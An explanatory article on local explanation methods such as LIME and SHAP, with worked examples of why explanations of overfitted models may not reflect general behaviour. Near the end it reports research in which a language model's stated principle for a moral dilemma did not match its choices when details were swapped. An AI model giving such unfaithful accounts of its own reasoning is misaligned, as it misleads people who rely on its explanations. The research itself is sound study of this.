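# Locally Faithful Explanations of Overfitted Models: What They Do and Do Not Show About General Behaviour

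## What do "locally faithful", "overfitted" and "general behaviour" mean?

A local explanation explains one prediction by a machine-learning model. It is usually a short list of input features, with a score for how far each one raised or lowered the output. A bank might attach such a list to a refused loan, or a hospital to a diagnosis, because the model is too complicated to read directly. The list can be right about that one decision without showing how the model treats everybody else. This is most worrying with an overfitted model, one that has fitted accidents of its training data, because its behaviour near a given input may reflect only one of those accidents.

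### Models and overfitting

Here, a model is a function from inputs to outputs. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, define a classifier as a function from all possible instances to labels. Training uses a finite sample of examples, but the resulting function has a value at every input, including inputs nobody has seen yet. A model's general behaviour is how it maps inputs to outputs across the inputs it is likely to receive.

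To find out whether a model has learned something that carries over, developers split their labelled examples. They fit the model on the training data and keep the rest, the held-out or test data, away from it. Training error is the share of training examples the model gets wrong. What developers would really like to know is the probability that the model h misclassifies a fresh example,

L_D(h) = P[h(X) ≠ Y],

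where D is the distribution that produces inputs X and correct labels Y. Nobody knows D, so nobody can calculate this number. The error on the held-out data, or test error, serves as an estimate of it.

Suppose a lender splits the records of 200 old loans into a training half and a held-out half, each with 100 loans and 30 defaults. One model stores the names and outcomes of the training borrowers and predicts repayment for anyone else. It makes no mistakes on the training half and 30 on the held-out half. Another model predicts default whenever a borrower's debts exceed half of their income. It makes 12 mistakes on the training half and 13 on the held-out half. The gap between training and held-out error is 30 percentage points for the memorising model and one point for the debt rule. The memorising model is worse despite its perfect training record, because it makes more mistakes on the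 held-out loans.

According to *Supervised Machine Learning*, a chapter of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, the gap arises because the learner relies on regularities that appear in the training examples but not in the test examples or in the world. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, show both the gap and its cause in a simulation. They generated data from a known formula and fitted three models to it. Linear regression underfitted, with high error on both training and test data. A support vector machine did well on both. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, had low training error and much higher test error. Because they knew the formula, they could also compare each model's average response to a feature with the true response. The forest's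 curves were noisy, especially towards the ends of each feature's range, so the overfitting showed in its general behaviour as well as in its test error.

A model can fit its training data perfectly without being overfitted. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained an image classifier with about 1.65 million parameters on CIFAR10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, using either the true labels or random ones. Training accuracy was 100% in both cases. On test images, the network scored between about 86% and 89% with true labels, depending on the training settings, and 9.78% with random labels, where guessing would get 10%. Sterkenburg and colleagues call a perfect fit that still does well on new data "benign interpolation", because "overfitting" already implies poor results on new data.

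If noisy labels make even the best possible classifier wrong on a share q of cases, a model with zero training error must have a gap of at least q between its training error and its error on new data. If q is 10%, that gap is at least ten percentage points. *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, uses "overfitting" more loosely, for any closer fit to the training data than to the underlying distribution, and notes that the best deep-learning models often do far better on training data than on held-out data. It seems more useful to keep "overfitted" for a model that has fitted accidents of its training data and so does markedly worse on new data, though how much worse counts as "markedly" is a judgement call.

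Test error has two limits that matter for explanations. It is an average over many inputs, so it does not show where a model has learned accidental patterns. A model with a respectable score may make sound predictions for most applicants and absurd ones for a few. Test error also fails to reveal accidental patterns that the held-out data share with the training data. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the target in both the training and validation data, so a model that relied on the ID would have scored well on both.

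### How local explanations work

Global methods describe a model's average behaviour over the whole data distribution. A partial dependence plot, for example, shows how the average prediction changes as one feature varies. Local methods, of which LIME and SHAP are the best known, explain individual predictions. A local explanation is locally faithful when it correctly describes how the model behaves at or very near the input. Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, consider this the minimum requirement for a meaningful explanation and note that it does not imply faithfulness to the model as a whole.

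A toy model can illustrate what the methods compute. It scores a loan applicant's risk by multiplying the number of missed payments by the number of open loans. An applicant with 3 missed payments and 2 open loans scores 6 and wants to know why.

LIME needs no access to the inside of the model, only the ability to run it. The procedure goes as follows.

1. Rewrite the input as a row of on/off switches, one for each piece that a person can understand. For a text the pieces are words, and for an image they are patches of similar pixels.
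2. Turn off random subsets of the switches to make many altered copies of the input, run the model on each copy, and record the outputs.
3. Weight each copy z by its closeness to the original input x, using π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls away.
4. Fit a simple model to the weighted outputs, usually a linear one with at most K non-zero coefficients. Those coefficients are the explanation.

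The simple model is known as a surrogate, and the altered copies with their weights make up the neighbourhood. In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g).

Here f is the model, and L measures the misfit between f and g in the neighbourhood by summing, over all the copies, π_x(z) times the squared difference between their outputs. Ω(g) penalises complexity. In the text version, it is infinite for any surrogate that uses more than K words and zero otherwise. Ribeiro and colleagues note that if the model is highly non-linear even within the neighbourhood, there may be no faithful linear surrogate. They suggest measuring the misfit on the copies and reporting it to the user, which is one kind of fidelity score.

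The toy model has only two switches. If "off" means zero, the model outputs 6 for the copy with both switches on and 0 for the other three. Swapping the switches leaves these outputs unchanged, so LIME gives both switches equal scores, provided closeness depends only on how many switches are off.

SHAP starts somewhere else. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, begin with the average prediction, which is the best guess for someone who knows nothing about the applicant, and divide the distance from there to the actual prediction among the features. The scores φ satisfy

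f(x) = E[f(z)] + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M,

so they always sum to the prediction minus the average prediction. To get each score, SHAP reveals the features one at a time, notes how far each one moves the expected prediction, and averages over every order in which the features could appear. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players.

Suppose applicants average 1 missed payment and 1 open loan, and the two numbers are unrelated. The average score is then 1, which leaves 5 of this applicant's 6 points to divide between the two features. Revealing the missed payments first raises the expected score from 1 to 3, and revealing the loans then raises it to 6. Revealing the loans first raises it from 1 to 2, and revealing the missed payments then raises it to 6. Missed payments contributed 2 points in one order and 4 in the other, so their score is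 the average, 3. Open loans contributed 3 and 1, so their score is 2. In a linear model with unrelated features, the order makes no difference, and each feature's score is its coefficient times its distance from the average.

A gradient explanation, the simplest kind, lists the model's local slopes, one per feature. At 3 missed payments and 2 open loans, the toy score rises at a rate of 2 per extra missed payment and 3 per extra open loan. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, point out that a feature can matter a good deal to a prediction and still have a slope near zero if the model is flat at that point.

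| Method | Missed payments | Open loans | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | equal | equal | copies with features set to zero |
| SHAP | 3 | 2 | the average applicant |
| Gradient | 2 | 3 | an applicant a tiny step away |

These lists rank the features in three different orders (counting a tie as an order), and none contains a mistake. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a study should report the choices behind its scores along with the scores. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, describe eight methods, including LIME, plain gradients and the regression form of SHAP, as ways of fitting a simple function to the model. In their account, the methods differ only in the neighbourhood they use and in how they measure misfit.

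"Local" therefore has several meanings. The slopes describe the model in an arbitrarily small region around the applicant. SHAP is local mainly in that it concerns one applicant, since its calculation uses predictions for people with quite different numbers. The property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy requires the scores to add up correctly at the input itself and places no condition on nearby inputs.

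### Overfitting in the explainer

A surrogate is itself a model, trained on the altered copies. Han and colleagues say that the copies should be split into training, validation and test sets, as in any learning problem. As far as they know, implementations of LIME do not do this, so a surrogate can overfit to a small number of copies. For example, a linear surrogate with ten free coefficients can generally reproduce the outputs for ten copies exactly and still be far off on an eleventh.

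This is explainer overfitting, which is easy to confuse with overfitting in the model. We can detect an overfitted surrogate by comparing its outputs with the model's on fresh copies from the same neighbourhood, which requires no correct labels. Detecting an overfitted model requires fresh labelled examples, so that its outputs can be compared with the labels. A model that does well on new data can still receive a badly overfitted surrogate, in which case the explanation is not locally faithful. The harder case is a surrogate that matches the model on fresh copies when the model itself does badly on fresh examples. The explanation then accurately describes behaviour that may be an accident of the training data.

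### The prediction, the rest of the model, and the world

People use a list of feature scores to try to answer at least three questions: why the model gave this output, how it treats other inputs, and what actually makes borrowers default. Molnar and colleagues note that most interpretation methods describe the model, although analysts often want to understand the real process that produced the data. If the model approximates that process well, an explanation of the model can also help explain the process. There is much less reason to expect this with an overfitted model.

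*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows that which explanation is better can depend on whether it is meant to describe the model or the data. It compares two versions of SHAP. The interventional version breaks the correlations between the features whose values are given and the rest, so a feature that the model never uses gets a score of zero. The observational version keeps those correlations, so an unused feature can get a nonzero score if it is correlated with one the model uses.

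A refused borrower who wants to know what to change needs an account of the bank's model. Using records from a peer-to-peer lending site, Chen and colleagues reset each applicant's features to the average in order of their SHAP scores. The model's predicted risk of default fell far more when they followed the interventional ranking than when they followed the observational one. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response, by contrast, cares little about the particular model. When Chen and colleagues simulated a response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000, the observational ranking recovered more of the 40 than the interventional one did.

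That contrast is between the model and the world, and much of the dispute over SHAP has been about it. What a locally faithful explanation reveals about an overfitted model's general behaviour is a question only about the model. It concerns the step from one prediction to the same model's outputs on other inputs, and an explanation can be fully true to the model, in Chen and colleagues' sense, without justifying that step. From the start, Ribeiro and colleagues distinguished trusting a prediction from trusting a model. They offered a single explanation only for trust in the prediction. For trust in the model, they proposed a set of explanations chosen to represent its behaviour across many inputs.

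## How can an explanation be right about one prediction and silent about the rest?

Ribeiro and colleagues point out that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity, because the features that determine one prediction may have no effect elsewhere and may not include those that matter for most inputs. Global fidelity does imply local fidelity, since an explanation that matches the model everywhere also matches it near any particular input. The argument about overfitted models builds on this point with a claim about where the local behaviour comes from.

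### The argument in steps

1. A locally faithful explanation correctly describes the model's outputs at one input and in a small neighbourhood around it.
2. Two models can agree throughout that neighbourhood and differ everywhere else.
3. So the explanation alone does not show how the model behaves elsewhere. Anyone who extends it needs a further reason to think that the model treats other inputs in the same way.
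4. If the model has learned a pattern that holds generally, that pattern supplies the reason.
5. In an overfitted model, the behaviour near an input may come from an accident of the training data, and an accident has no reason to repeat itself at other inputs.
6. So a locally faithful explanation of an overfitted model may describe something that happens at this input and almost nowhere else.

Steps 1 to 3 are a matter of logic and apply to any model. An extreme case makes them vivid. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, treat a local explanation of a classifier f as a pair: a region R around the input, and a simple classifier g that stands in for f on that region. They then define two quantities. The local loss is the share of inputs in the region on which g and f disagree,

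P[g(X) ≠ f(X) | X is in R],

and the local mass is the share of all inputs that fall in the region,

P[X is in R].

If the region shrinks to the single input x and g always outputs the constant value f(x), the local loss is zero and the explanation is perfectly faithful. But it is also "obviously worthless", as they put it, because it only repeats the model's output.

Step 5 is an empirical claim, and *How Good is your Explanation?* (Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar point about image classifiers. It argues that a high fidelity score shows that an explanation reflects the model's strategies, whether or not those strategies are general. Its experiments with deliberately damaged models support this, and it notes that even a random model could receive an explanation with high fidelity. A later thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), describes a more general explanation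 as one that stays much the same when the model is retrained without the image being explained. Such an explanation draws on many training examples, whereas one that changes a lot may have depended on that image.

### A model with one memorised label

A model with a single input is enough to see the argument at work. Suppose that x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the correct output is 2x. One training example, at x = 0.5, has the label 1.6 instead of 1.0, perhaps because somebody mistyped it. The model has learned the trend and has also memorised the bad label:

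f(x) = 2x + 0.6·exp(−(x − 0.5)²/(2·0.01²)).

The second term is a spike that is 0.6 high at x = 0.5 and falls below 0.01 by the time x is 0.03 away.

Someone now asks for an explanation of the prediction at x = 0.51. The output there is

f(0.51) = 1.02 + 0.6·exp(−0.5) ≈ 1.38,

and the slope is

f′(0.51) = 2 − 0.6·exp(−0.5)·(0.01/0.01²) ≈ −34.4.

A gradient explanation would therefore give x a large negative score: raise x a little and the output drops sharply. This is true. At x = 0.511 the output has already fallen from 1.384 to 1.350. But a reader who extends the same line to x = 0.6 will expect an output of about

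1.38 − 34.4 × 0.09 ≈ −1.7,

when the model actually gives 1.2. Over nearly the whole range, raising x raises the output.

Other explanations of the same model hold for most inputs. At x = 0.2 the slope is 2, and the line through that point with that slope stays within 0.1 of the model's output for about 96% of all inputs. The line at x = 0.51 does so for about 2%. Both lines match the model's value and slope exactly at the input they explain, so no test of faithfulness at that input could distinguish them. The spike noticeably changes the output for about 6% of inputs and the slope for about 8%, and explanations of all the other inputs are representative. Fel's retraining test would distinguish the two lines. If we removed the bad label and the retrained model still learned the trend, the slope at 0.51 would change from −34.4 to 2, while the slope at 0.2 would remain 2.

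Fitting a model to data can produce this "trend plus spikes" form without anyone adding the spikes by hand. *Benign overfitting and adaptive nonparametric regression* (2022) first describes the manual version, in which tiny spikes are added to a good estimate until it passes through every noisy label, with little effect on the average error. The paper calls this construction very artificial, but it also shows that one family of statistical estimators produces the spikes automatically. In *Mind the spikes*, Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) got a similar effect from neural networks by adding a small, rapid ripple to the activation function, the non-linear function that each unit applies to its input. A two-layer network with this ripple fitted noisy training labels and still did well on new data. When they put the learned weights into an ordinary network without the ripple, the spikes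 disappeared and the smooth trend remained. However, they had to design the activation function to get this form.

### The width of the neighbourhood

The slope of −34.4 describes an arbitrarily small neighbourhood. A surrogate fitted over a wider one has a different slope. The table below shows the least-squares straight line for each of five windows around x = 0.51, with all points in a window weighted equally. The last column gives R², a common fidelity score, which is the share of the variation in the model's outputs within the window that the line accounts for.

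| Window | Slope of the line | Line's value at 0.51 (model: 1.38) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.52 | −27.8 | 1.38 | 0.99 |
| 0.49 to 0.53 | −15.0 | 1.34 | 0.77 |
| 0.46 to 0.56 | 0.2 | 1.17 | 0.00 |
| 0.41 to 0.61 | 1.8 | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| 0.31 to 0.71 | 1.97 | 1.06 | 0.78 |

The widest window recovers the trend almost perfectly but explains this prediction poorly. The memorised label added 0.36 to the output at x = 0.51, and the line leaves out nearly all of that. It accurately explains why the output would normally be about 1.06, but not why it was 1.38. The narrow windows pick up the spike and miss the trend.

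The fidelity score does not determine which line to use. The lines for 0.49 to 0.53 and for 0.31 to 0.71 have almost the same R², but their slopes are −15 and 1.97 respectively. Each score is correct for its own window, so a reader who sees the score without the window cannot tell which of the two it describes.

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a legal and technical paper on automated decisions, contains an earlier example of the same kind. It fits lines to a wavy curve at one point over several ranges, and some of the lines slope in opposite directions. The paper compares this to a driver who asks which way is north. Pointing north is right for a short trip, but on a longer one the road that starts north may double back, and the driver would do better to ignore the compass and join the main road.

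The problem also occurs with LIME on real data, where the width setting σ acts as the window. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, worked out what LIME's default version for numerical tables computes when the number of copies is large. They show that a feature's score can change sign as the width changes, so a user could conclude that the feature raised the prediction at one width and lowered it at another. They observed this for a model trained on a dataset of wines. They also prove that all the scores shrink to zero as the width does. Gaudel et al. (2022), in *s-LIME*, observed this with a random forest, where LIME gave every feature a score of zero at a width of 0.1. A very small width may therefore produce an empty explanation instead of bringing LIME closer to the gradient.

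*OptiLIME* (2020) reports that, in a toy dataset with one variable, increasing the width lowered R² but made the explanation more stable from one run to the next. In the spike example, R² falls and then rises again as the window widens, because a wide enough window contains mostly trend. According to *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024), there is no widely accepted criterion for choosing the width when the true structure is unknown, as it usually is. We suspect no criterion could suit every purpose, because the best window depends on whether the reader wants to understand the spike or the trend.

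### Is overfitting really the cause?

The argument in six steps blames overfitting. Two kinds of counterexample suggest that this is not quite right.

Start with a badly overfitted model whose explanations generalise perfectly. Take 100 borrowers, describe each with 100 features, and assign each a label of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin. A linear model has one weight per feature, so fitting it means solving 100 equations in 100 unknowns:

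w·xᵢ = yᵢ, for i = 1, …, 100.

As long as no borrower's features are a weighted sum of the others', there is exactly one solution, and the model reproduces every coin toss. On new borrowers it is no better than chance, because there was nothing to learn. But the gradient of a linear model is the same list of weights w at every input, so

f(z) = f(x) + w·(z − x) for every x and z.

The model has learned only accidental patterns in its training data, but a single local explanation describes it everywhere, because one borrower's score and gradient are enough to calculate the score of every other possible borrower.

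LIME also does well here. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, for a linear model, LIME's scores are proportional to the model's weights and that features the model ignores get a score of zero, apart from sampling noise. The constant of proportionality depends on which range the feature's value falls into, because the default version of LIME first sorts values into ranges. Haas and colleagues cite earlier proofs that typical linear models overfit harmfully when they have about as many features as training examples, so this example is not unusual.

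The error is in step 5, which assumes that an accident of the training data affects the model only near the example that caused it. In a linear model, the accidents go into the weights, which apply to every input, so each accident affects predictions everywhere. The reader needs to know that the model is linear, though, because a function can stay extremely close to a straight line everywhere and still have any slope at a given point.

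The other counterexamples are models that have not overfitted and still behave differently from place to place. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give a clean one. Their inputs lie on three concentric spheres of slightly different sizes, and the classifier outputs −1 on the middle sphere and +1 on the other two. It makes no mistakes and contains no memorised noise. Now try to explain its output at a point on the outer sphere with a linear classifier that holds within some ball. If the ball is large, the spheres curve too much for a flat boundary to separate them. If it is small enough for a flat boundary to work, it contains hardly any inputs. They prove that, in d dimensions, every such explanation has either a local loss of at least 1/6 or a local mass of at most

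3^(1−d).

With 20 features, this means that an explanation with a loss below 1/6 covers less than one input in a billion. Such an explanation is also very hard to check from the outside, because an auditor who sees only inputs, outputs and explanations may need a number of cases roughly inversely proportional to the local mass, which is the share of inputs the explanation covers.

They constructed this example as a worst case, and explanations often do better on real tabular data. But milder versions of the problem are easy to find. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, trained a random forest to separate two interlocking crescents of points. It did well on test data, with an AUC of 0.93 (a measure of how well a model ranks one class above the other, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The boundary between the classes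 bends, so the correct local explanation depends on which point is being explained. But LIME, with its default settings, produced similar lines for three widely separated points. The lines followed the overall shape of the boundary and often ran in the wrong direction for the part nearest the point being explained.

Laugel and colleagues got more faithful explanations by drawing the altered copies from around the nearest part of the boundary. Near the explained input, the surrogate's average agreement with the model rose from 0.67 to 0.85 on a credit dataset and from 0.89 to 0.97 on the crescents. In the crescent example they illustrate, the improved line no longer resembled the overall boundary. The explanation had become more faithful locally but less informative about the model as a whole, although the model performed well on new data.

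Haas and colleagues study regression with a fixed number of features, using kernel methods and very wide neural networks. They consider models that fit noise in their training labels and are not much spikier than the smoothest model of the same kind that passes through all the labels. They prove that the predictions of such models stay worse than the best possible ones, however much data the models receive. To fit the noise and still predict well, a model needs large derivatives, which in practice means narrow spikes. A model that has memorised noise can therefore have a good test score and very misleading slopes near the training examples. In the worked example, the spike adds only about 0.006 to the mean squared error, so the model is barely overfitted, if at all, on the definition used here, but its explanation at x = 0.51 is extremely unrepresentative of its general behaviour.

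### What matters instead

The argument seems better if it is based on how much the model's behaviour varies between inputs and whether the explained input is typical, rather than on whether the model is overfitted.

For smooth models, variation has a convenient measure. If the second derivative of f is never larger than M in size, the tangent line at x misses the model's output at another point z by at most

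½·M·(z − x)².

A linear model has M = 0, so its tangent matches the model everywhere, regardless of the training data. In the spike model, M is 6,000, so the formula guarantees an error below 0.1 only for inputs within about 0.006 of the explained one.

The guarantee covers the worst case, but the tangent at x = 0.2 does far better because 0.2 lies on the trend, as most other inputs do. An input picked at random would have about an 8% chance of falling in the distorted region. However, people usually ask for an explanation when a prediction surprises them, and 1.38 is surprising when inputs a little further away get about 1.0. We therefore expect requests for explanations to fall on atypical inputs more often than those inputs' share of the data suggests, although we have no measurement of how much more often.

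Overfitting still matters on this account, because it is a common cause of both problems. A flexible model that fits noise tends to vary more than the process it models, and its most unusual behaviour tends to occur near particular training examples. Overfitting is therefore a good reason for suspicion, but neither overfitting nor a good test score settles whether a given explanation generalises. A list of feature scores does not show how much the model varies or how typical the input is, so the user has to get both from somewhere else.

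### "It was only meant to be local"

One could object that a single LIME explanation was never offered as a guide to the whole model. On this view, criticising it for not describing the model's behaviour on other inputs is like criticising one patient's diagnosis for not describing other patients.

This seems right to us as a defence of the methods. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, agree that local explanations by definition hold only for a specific decision and are no evidence that the model as a whole is trustworthy. They compare such explanations to Newtonian physics, which works for most everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Engineers can rely on it because they know roughly where it fails, but people who receive a local explanation usually don't know where it fails. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that recipients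 need to know where the approximation is reliable, where it breaks down and where its accuracy is uncertain, and that the field mostly avoids the work of finding this out. They expect most current methods to produce explanations that are, at best, "locally reliable but globally misleading".

The objection is weaker as a description of what people do with explanations. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at roughly 30 organisations. About 30 of those people discussed how their organisations used explanations. The main users of local explanations were engineers and data scientists who wanted to audit a model before deployment, and people affected by the decisions rarely saw the explanations. No interviewee reported deploying a global method. So the organisations in this sample were largely using explanations of single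 predictions to judge whole models.

This evidence is limited because most of the organisations that used explanations belonged to one industry and civil-society partnership, and practice may well have changed since 2019. An engineer who audits a model may also read hundreds of explanations and compare them with expert opinion, which is much safer than relying on one. The interviews show that people draw wider conclusions from local explanations, but measuring how often those conclusions are wrong requires experiments on readers.

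A locally faithful explanation can also mislead people who care only about their own case. A refused applicant usually wants to know what to change, and any change means moving to a different input, where the explanation may not hold. In the example from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, a person wants to lower a score to −10. The line that matches the curve exactly at that person's position predicts a score of −10 at −2.5, but the true score there is 91.5.

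The local slope is an equally bad guide to changing the spike model's output. Suppose someone at x = 0.51 needs an output below 1. The slope of −34.4 implies that they should raise x, and the line predicts an output of about zero at x = 0.55. The model's actual output there is 1.10, and it stays above about 1.07 for every x above 0.51. The person would have to lower x to about 0.475, and the output would rise to about 1.6 before falling.

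## Does the gap close if faithfulness is defined more strictly?

The slope of −34.4 at x = 0.51 describes the spike model correctly at that input but is badly wrong almost everywhere else. One could reply that an explanation should count as faithful only if it also holds for other inputs. Under that definition, a faithful explanation could not mislead anyone about those inputs.

Researchers disagree about what makes an explanation faithful. On the narrow view, it must describe the model correctly at or very near the explained input. On the broader view, it must also help someone predict what the model will do with related inputs. The broader view fits how people read explanations. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) note in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, a survey of the mathematical definitions in use, that users often assume an explanation for one input also applies to inputs they regard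 as similar.

A general formula from the survey covers both views. Suppose that an explanation g can produce outputs of its own, as a surrogate can. We can then measure how unfaithful it is by adding up its errors over a set S of inputs of interest,

Σ L(f(z), g(z)), summed over every z in S,

where L measures the difference between two outputs. If S contains only the explained input, this is the narrow view. If S contains every input the model is likely to meet, a faithful explanation describes the model's general behaviour by definition. The straight line with slope −34.4 has no error at x = 0.51. Its average error is about 0.03 between 0.50 and 0.52, and about 9 between 0 and 1, where the model's own outputs never leave the range from 0 to 2. The line is the same in all three cases, and only S has changed.

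### Consistency and sufficiency

In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) proposed two measures that also depend on inputs other than the one being explained. They treated an explanation as a property of the input, such as "contains a zebra" for a photograph that a classifier labels "savannah".

Consistency requires that inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction. Sufficiency requires the same prediction for every input the explanation applies to, even if the explainer gave that input a different explanation. For example, if "contains a zebra" explains why one photograph was labelled "savannah", the classifier should also give that label to a photograph with a zebra and a baobab, even if the explanation for that photograph is "contains a baobab tree".

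Both are probabilities. Let e(x) be the explanation for x, and let X′ be a random input from the distribution the model will meet. Then

consistency at x = P[f(X′) = f(x) | e(X′) = e(x)],

sufficiency at x = P[f(X′) = f(x) | e(x) applies to X′].

Averaging either one over all inputs gives a score for the whole explainer.

Suppose 20 of a lender's 100 applicants have debts above half of their income. The model refuses 18 of these 20 and approves two. The explainer gives "debts above half of income" as the reason for 15 of the refusals, "three missed payments" for the other three, and "long-standing customer" for the two approvals. For each of the 15, consistency is 15/15 = 1 and sufficiency is 18/20 = 0.9.

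The training data also happens to include a 43-year-old borrower from Mill Lane who defaulted, and the model has learned to refuse anyone of that age on that street. It refuses a new applicant who fits this description, and the explanation is "lives in Mill Lane". This is locally correct, because the model would have approved the same person at another address. But the model approves the other nine applicants from Mill Lane, so sufficiency is only 1/10. Consistency is still 1, because nobody else received this explanation.

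Sufficiency can therefore expose the kind of explanation that makes overfitted models worrying. However, a more specific explanation can avoid the low score. "Lives in Mill Lane and is 43" would have applied to only one applicant, so its sufficiency would have been 1.

Consistency is a weaker test than it sounds. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that SHAP always has perfect consistency. Its scores add up to the prediction minus a constant, so two inputs with identical scores must have identical predictions. This holds for any model, however badly overfitted. LIME can fail the test. Their example is a two-feature model that outputs one label when the features have the same sign and another when the signs differ. The inputs (2.5, 0.5) and (−2.5, 0.5) get different labels, but LIME gives both the same explanation, with a score of 0.44 for the second feature and zero for the first.

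A low consistency score can also be misleading. The linear model that reproduced 100 coin tosses applies the same weights to every borrower, so its gradient explanation is identical for all of them. If the sign of the output determines the label and the two labels are equally common, consistency is 0.5, the lowest possible value with two labels. Yet the weights are enough to work out the label of any borrower whose details are known. Consistency is low because it measures how well someone could guess a prediction from the explanation without seeing the input. Someone who wants to know how a model treats other applicants would normally have their details as well.

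### When every input has its own explanation

An explainer that never gives the same explanation twice has perfect consistency, since each input is compared only with itself. If each explanation also applies to just one input, the explainer has perfect sufficiency too. An explainer that repeats the whole input as its explanation has both, for any model.

Dasgupta and colleagues prove that even a large test sample may not reveal the trick. Suppose there are infinitely many inputs, half with each label. One explainer gives every input its own explanation and scores 1 on both measures. A second explainer divides the inputs into pairs with opposite labels and gives each pair a shared explanation that applies to no other input, so it scores 0.5 on both. A finite random sample will almost surely contain no complete pair. Every explanation in the sample will then be different under either explainer,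 so the sample can't show whether the true score is 1 or 0.5.

Their estimator compares each input with others in the sample that share its explanation (or to which the explanation applies), and cautiously gives a score of zero to any input without such a partner. They tried it on a linear classifier of film reviews, with four ways of highlighting the words that supposedly explain a label. One was an anchor method, which looks for an if-then rule under which the model nearly always gives the same label.

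| Highlighted words | Consistency | Sufficiency | Share of explanations that are unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word with the largest weight in the model | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| An anchor | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| The first word of the review | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Every word of the review | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

By the definitions, the last row should contain two perfect scores. The zeros mean that the sample provides no evidence, not that it provides evidence of unfaithful explanations.

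The same thing happens with SHAP. Its consistency is provably 1, but the estimate for a model trained on census records was 0.02, because 98% of the explanations were unique. Rounding the SHAP scores down to one decimal place cut the unique share to 8% and raised the estimate to 0.95, but that estimate describes the rounded scores, which are not quite the explanations that SHAP produced. On a dataset of chess positions, the same rounding left the estimate at 0.00.

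In general, the sample has to be at least about as large as the number of distinct explanations. Dasgupta and colleagues used a decision tree with 2,048 leaves to explain itself, so that both true scores were 1, and needed 4,300 records before the estimate reached 0.9. This makes memorised examples hard to check, because such an example may affect only a few inputs, and its explanation may turn up once in the test sample or not at all.

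### Predicting a model's answers to related questions

A more direct approach is to give someone an explanation and see whether it helps them predict the model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* for language models that explain their own answers. They explicitly take the broader view that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs.

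The observer in their experiment is a second language model. It sees a question, such as whether a described patient has heart disease, together with the first model's answer. It also sees a related question about a slightly different patient, and has to predict how the first model will answer it. The observer makes this prediction once without the first model's explanation and once with it. If A₀ and A₁ are the shares of correct predictions without and with the explanation, the score is

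(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver. A score of 1 means that the explanations make prediction perfect, and a negative score means that they make it worse. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, so the score was 9.55/27.5, or about 35%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models. The strongest were near the frontier at the time but have since been overtaken. They used five observers and 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets on medicine, business and ethics. The cases in each pair generally differed in at most two features. For six of the datasets, both cases were existing entries, although one of the six is synthetic. Automatic editing can create impossible cases, such as a patient in her thirties who reached menopause at 40 or later.

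Explanations raised accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. This is decent evidence that explanations of single answers can carry some information about nearby ones. But the gains were 11% to 36.5% of the possible improvement, and random variation in the answers explains only part of the shortfall. For one model, explanations achieved 35.6% of the possible improvement, while an observer who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have achieved 77.8%.

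Some explanations made observers' predictions worse. For the ten models with reported figures, about 6% to 15% of explanations were followed by wrong predictions from all five observers. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a self-driving car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve. On dilemmas of this kind, explanations from one of Google's Gemma 3 models scored about −30%, meaning observers would have predicted better without them.

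It is less clear that the score measures faithfulness to a particular model. Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the score was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with borrowed ones, and in every family the borrowed explanations gave roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. Mayne and colleagues emphasise the remaining difference, which they take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. For an overfitted model, the similarity seems more important. Another model is unlikely to have memorised the same accidental pattern, so its explanation would leave that pattern out and could still score well on average.

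The score also depends on the observer. Without explanations, observers too often predicted that the answer would change. One observer made this mistake in 35% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and in 18% when it had the explanation. So part of the measured benefit came from correcting a bias in the observers. The two strongest observers gained about five points from explanations, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three.

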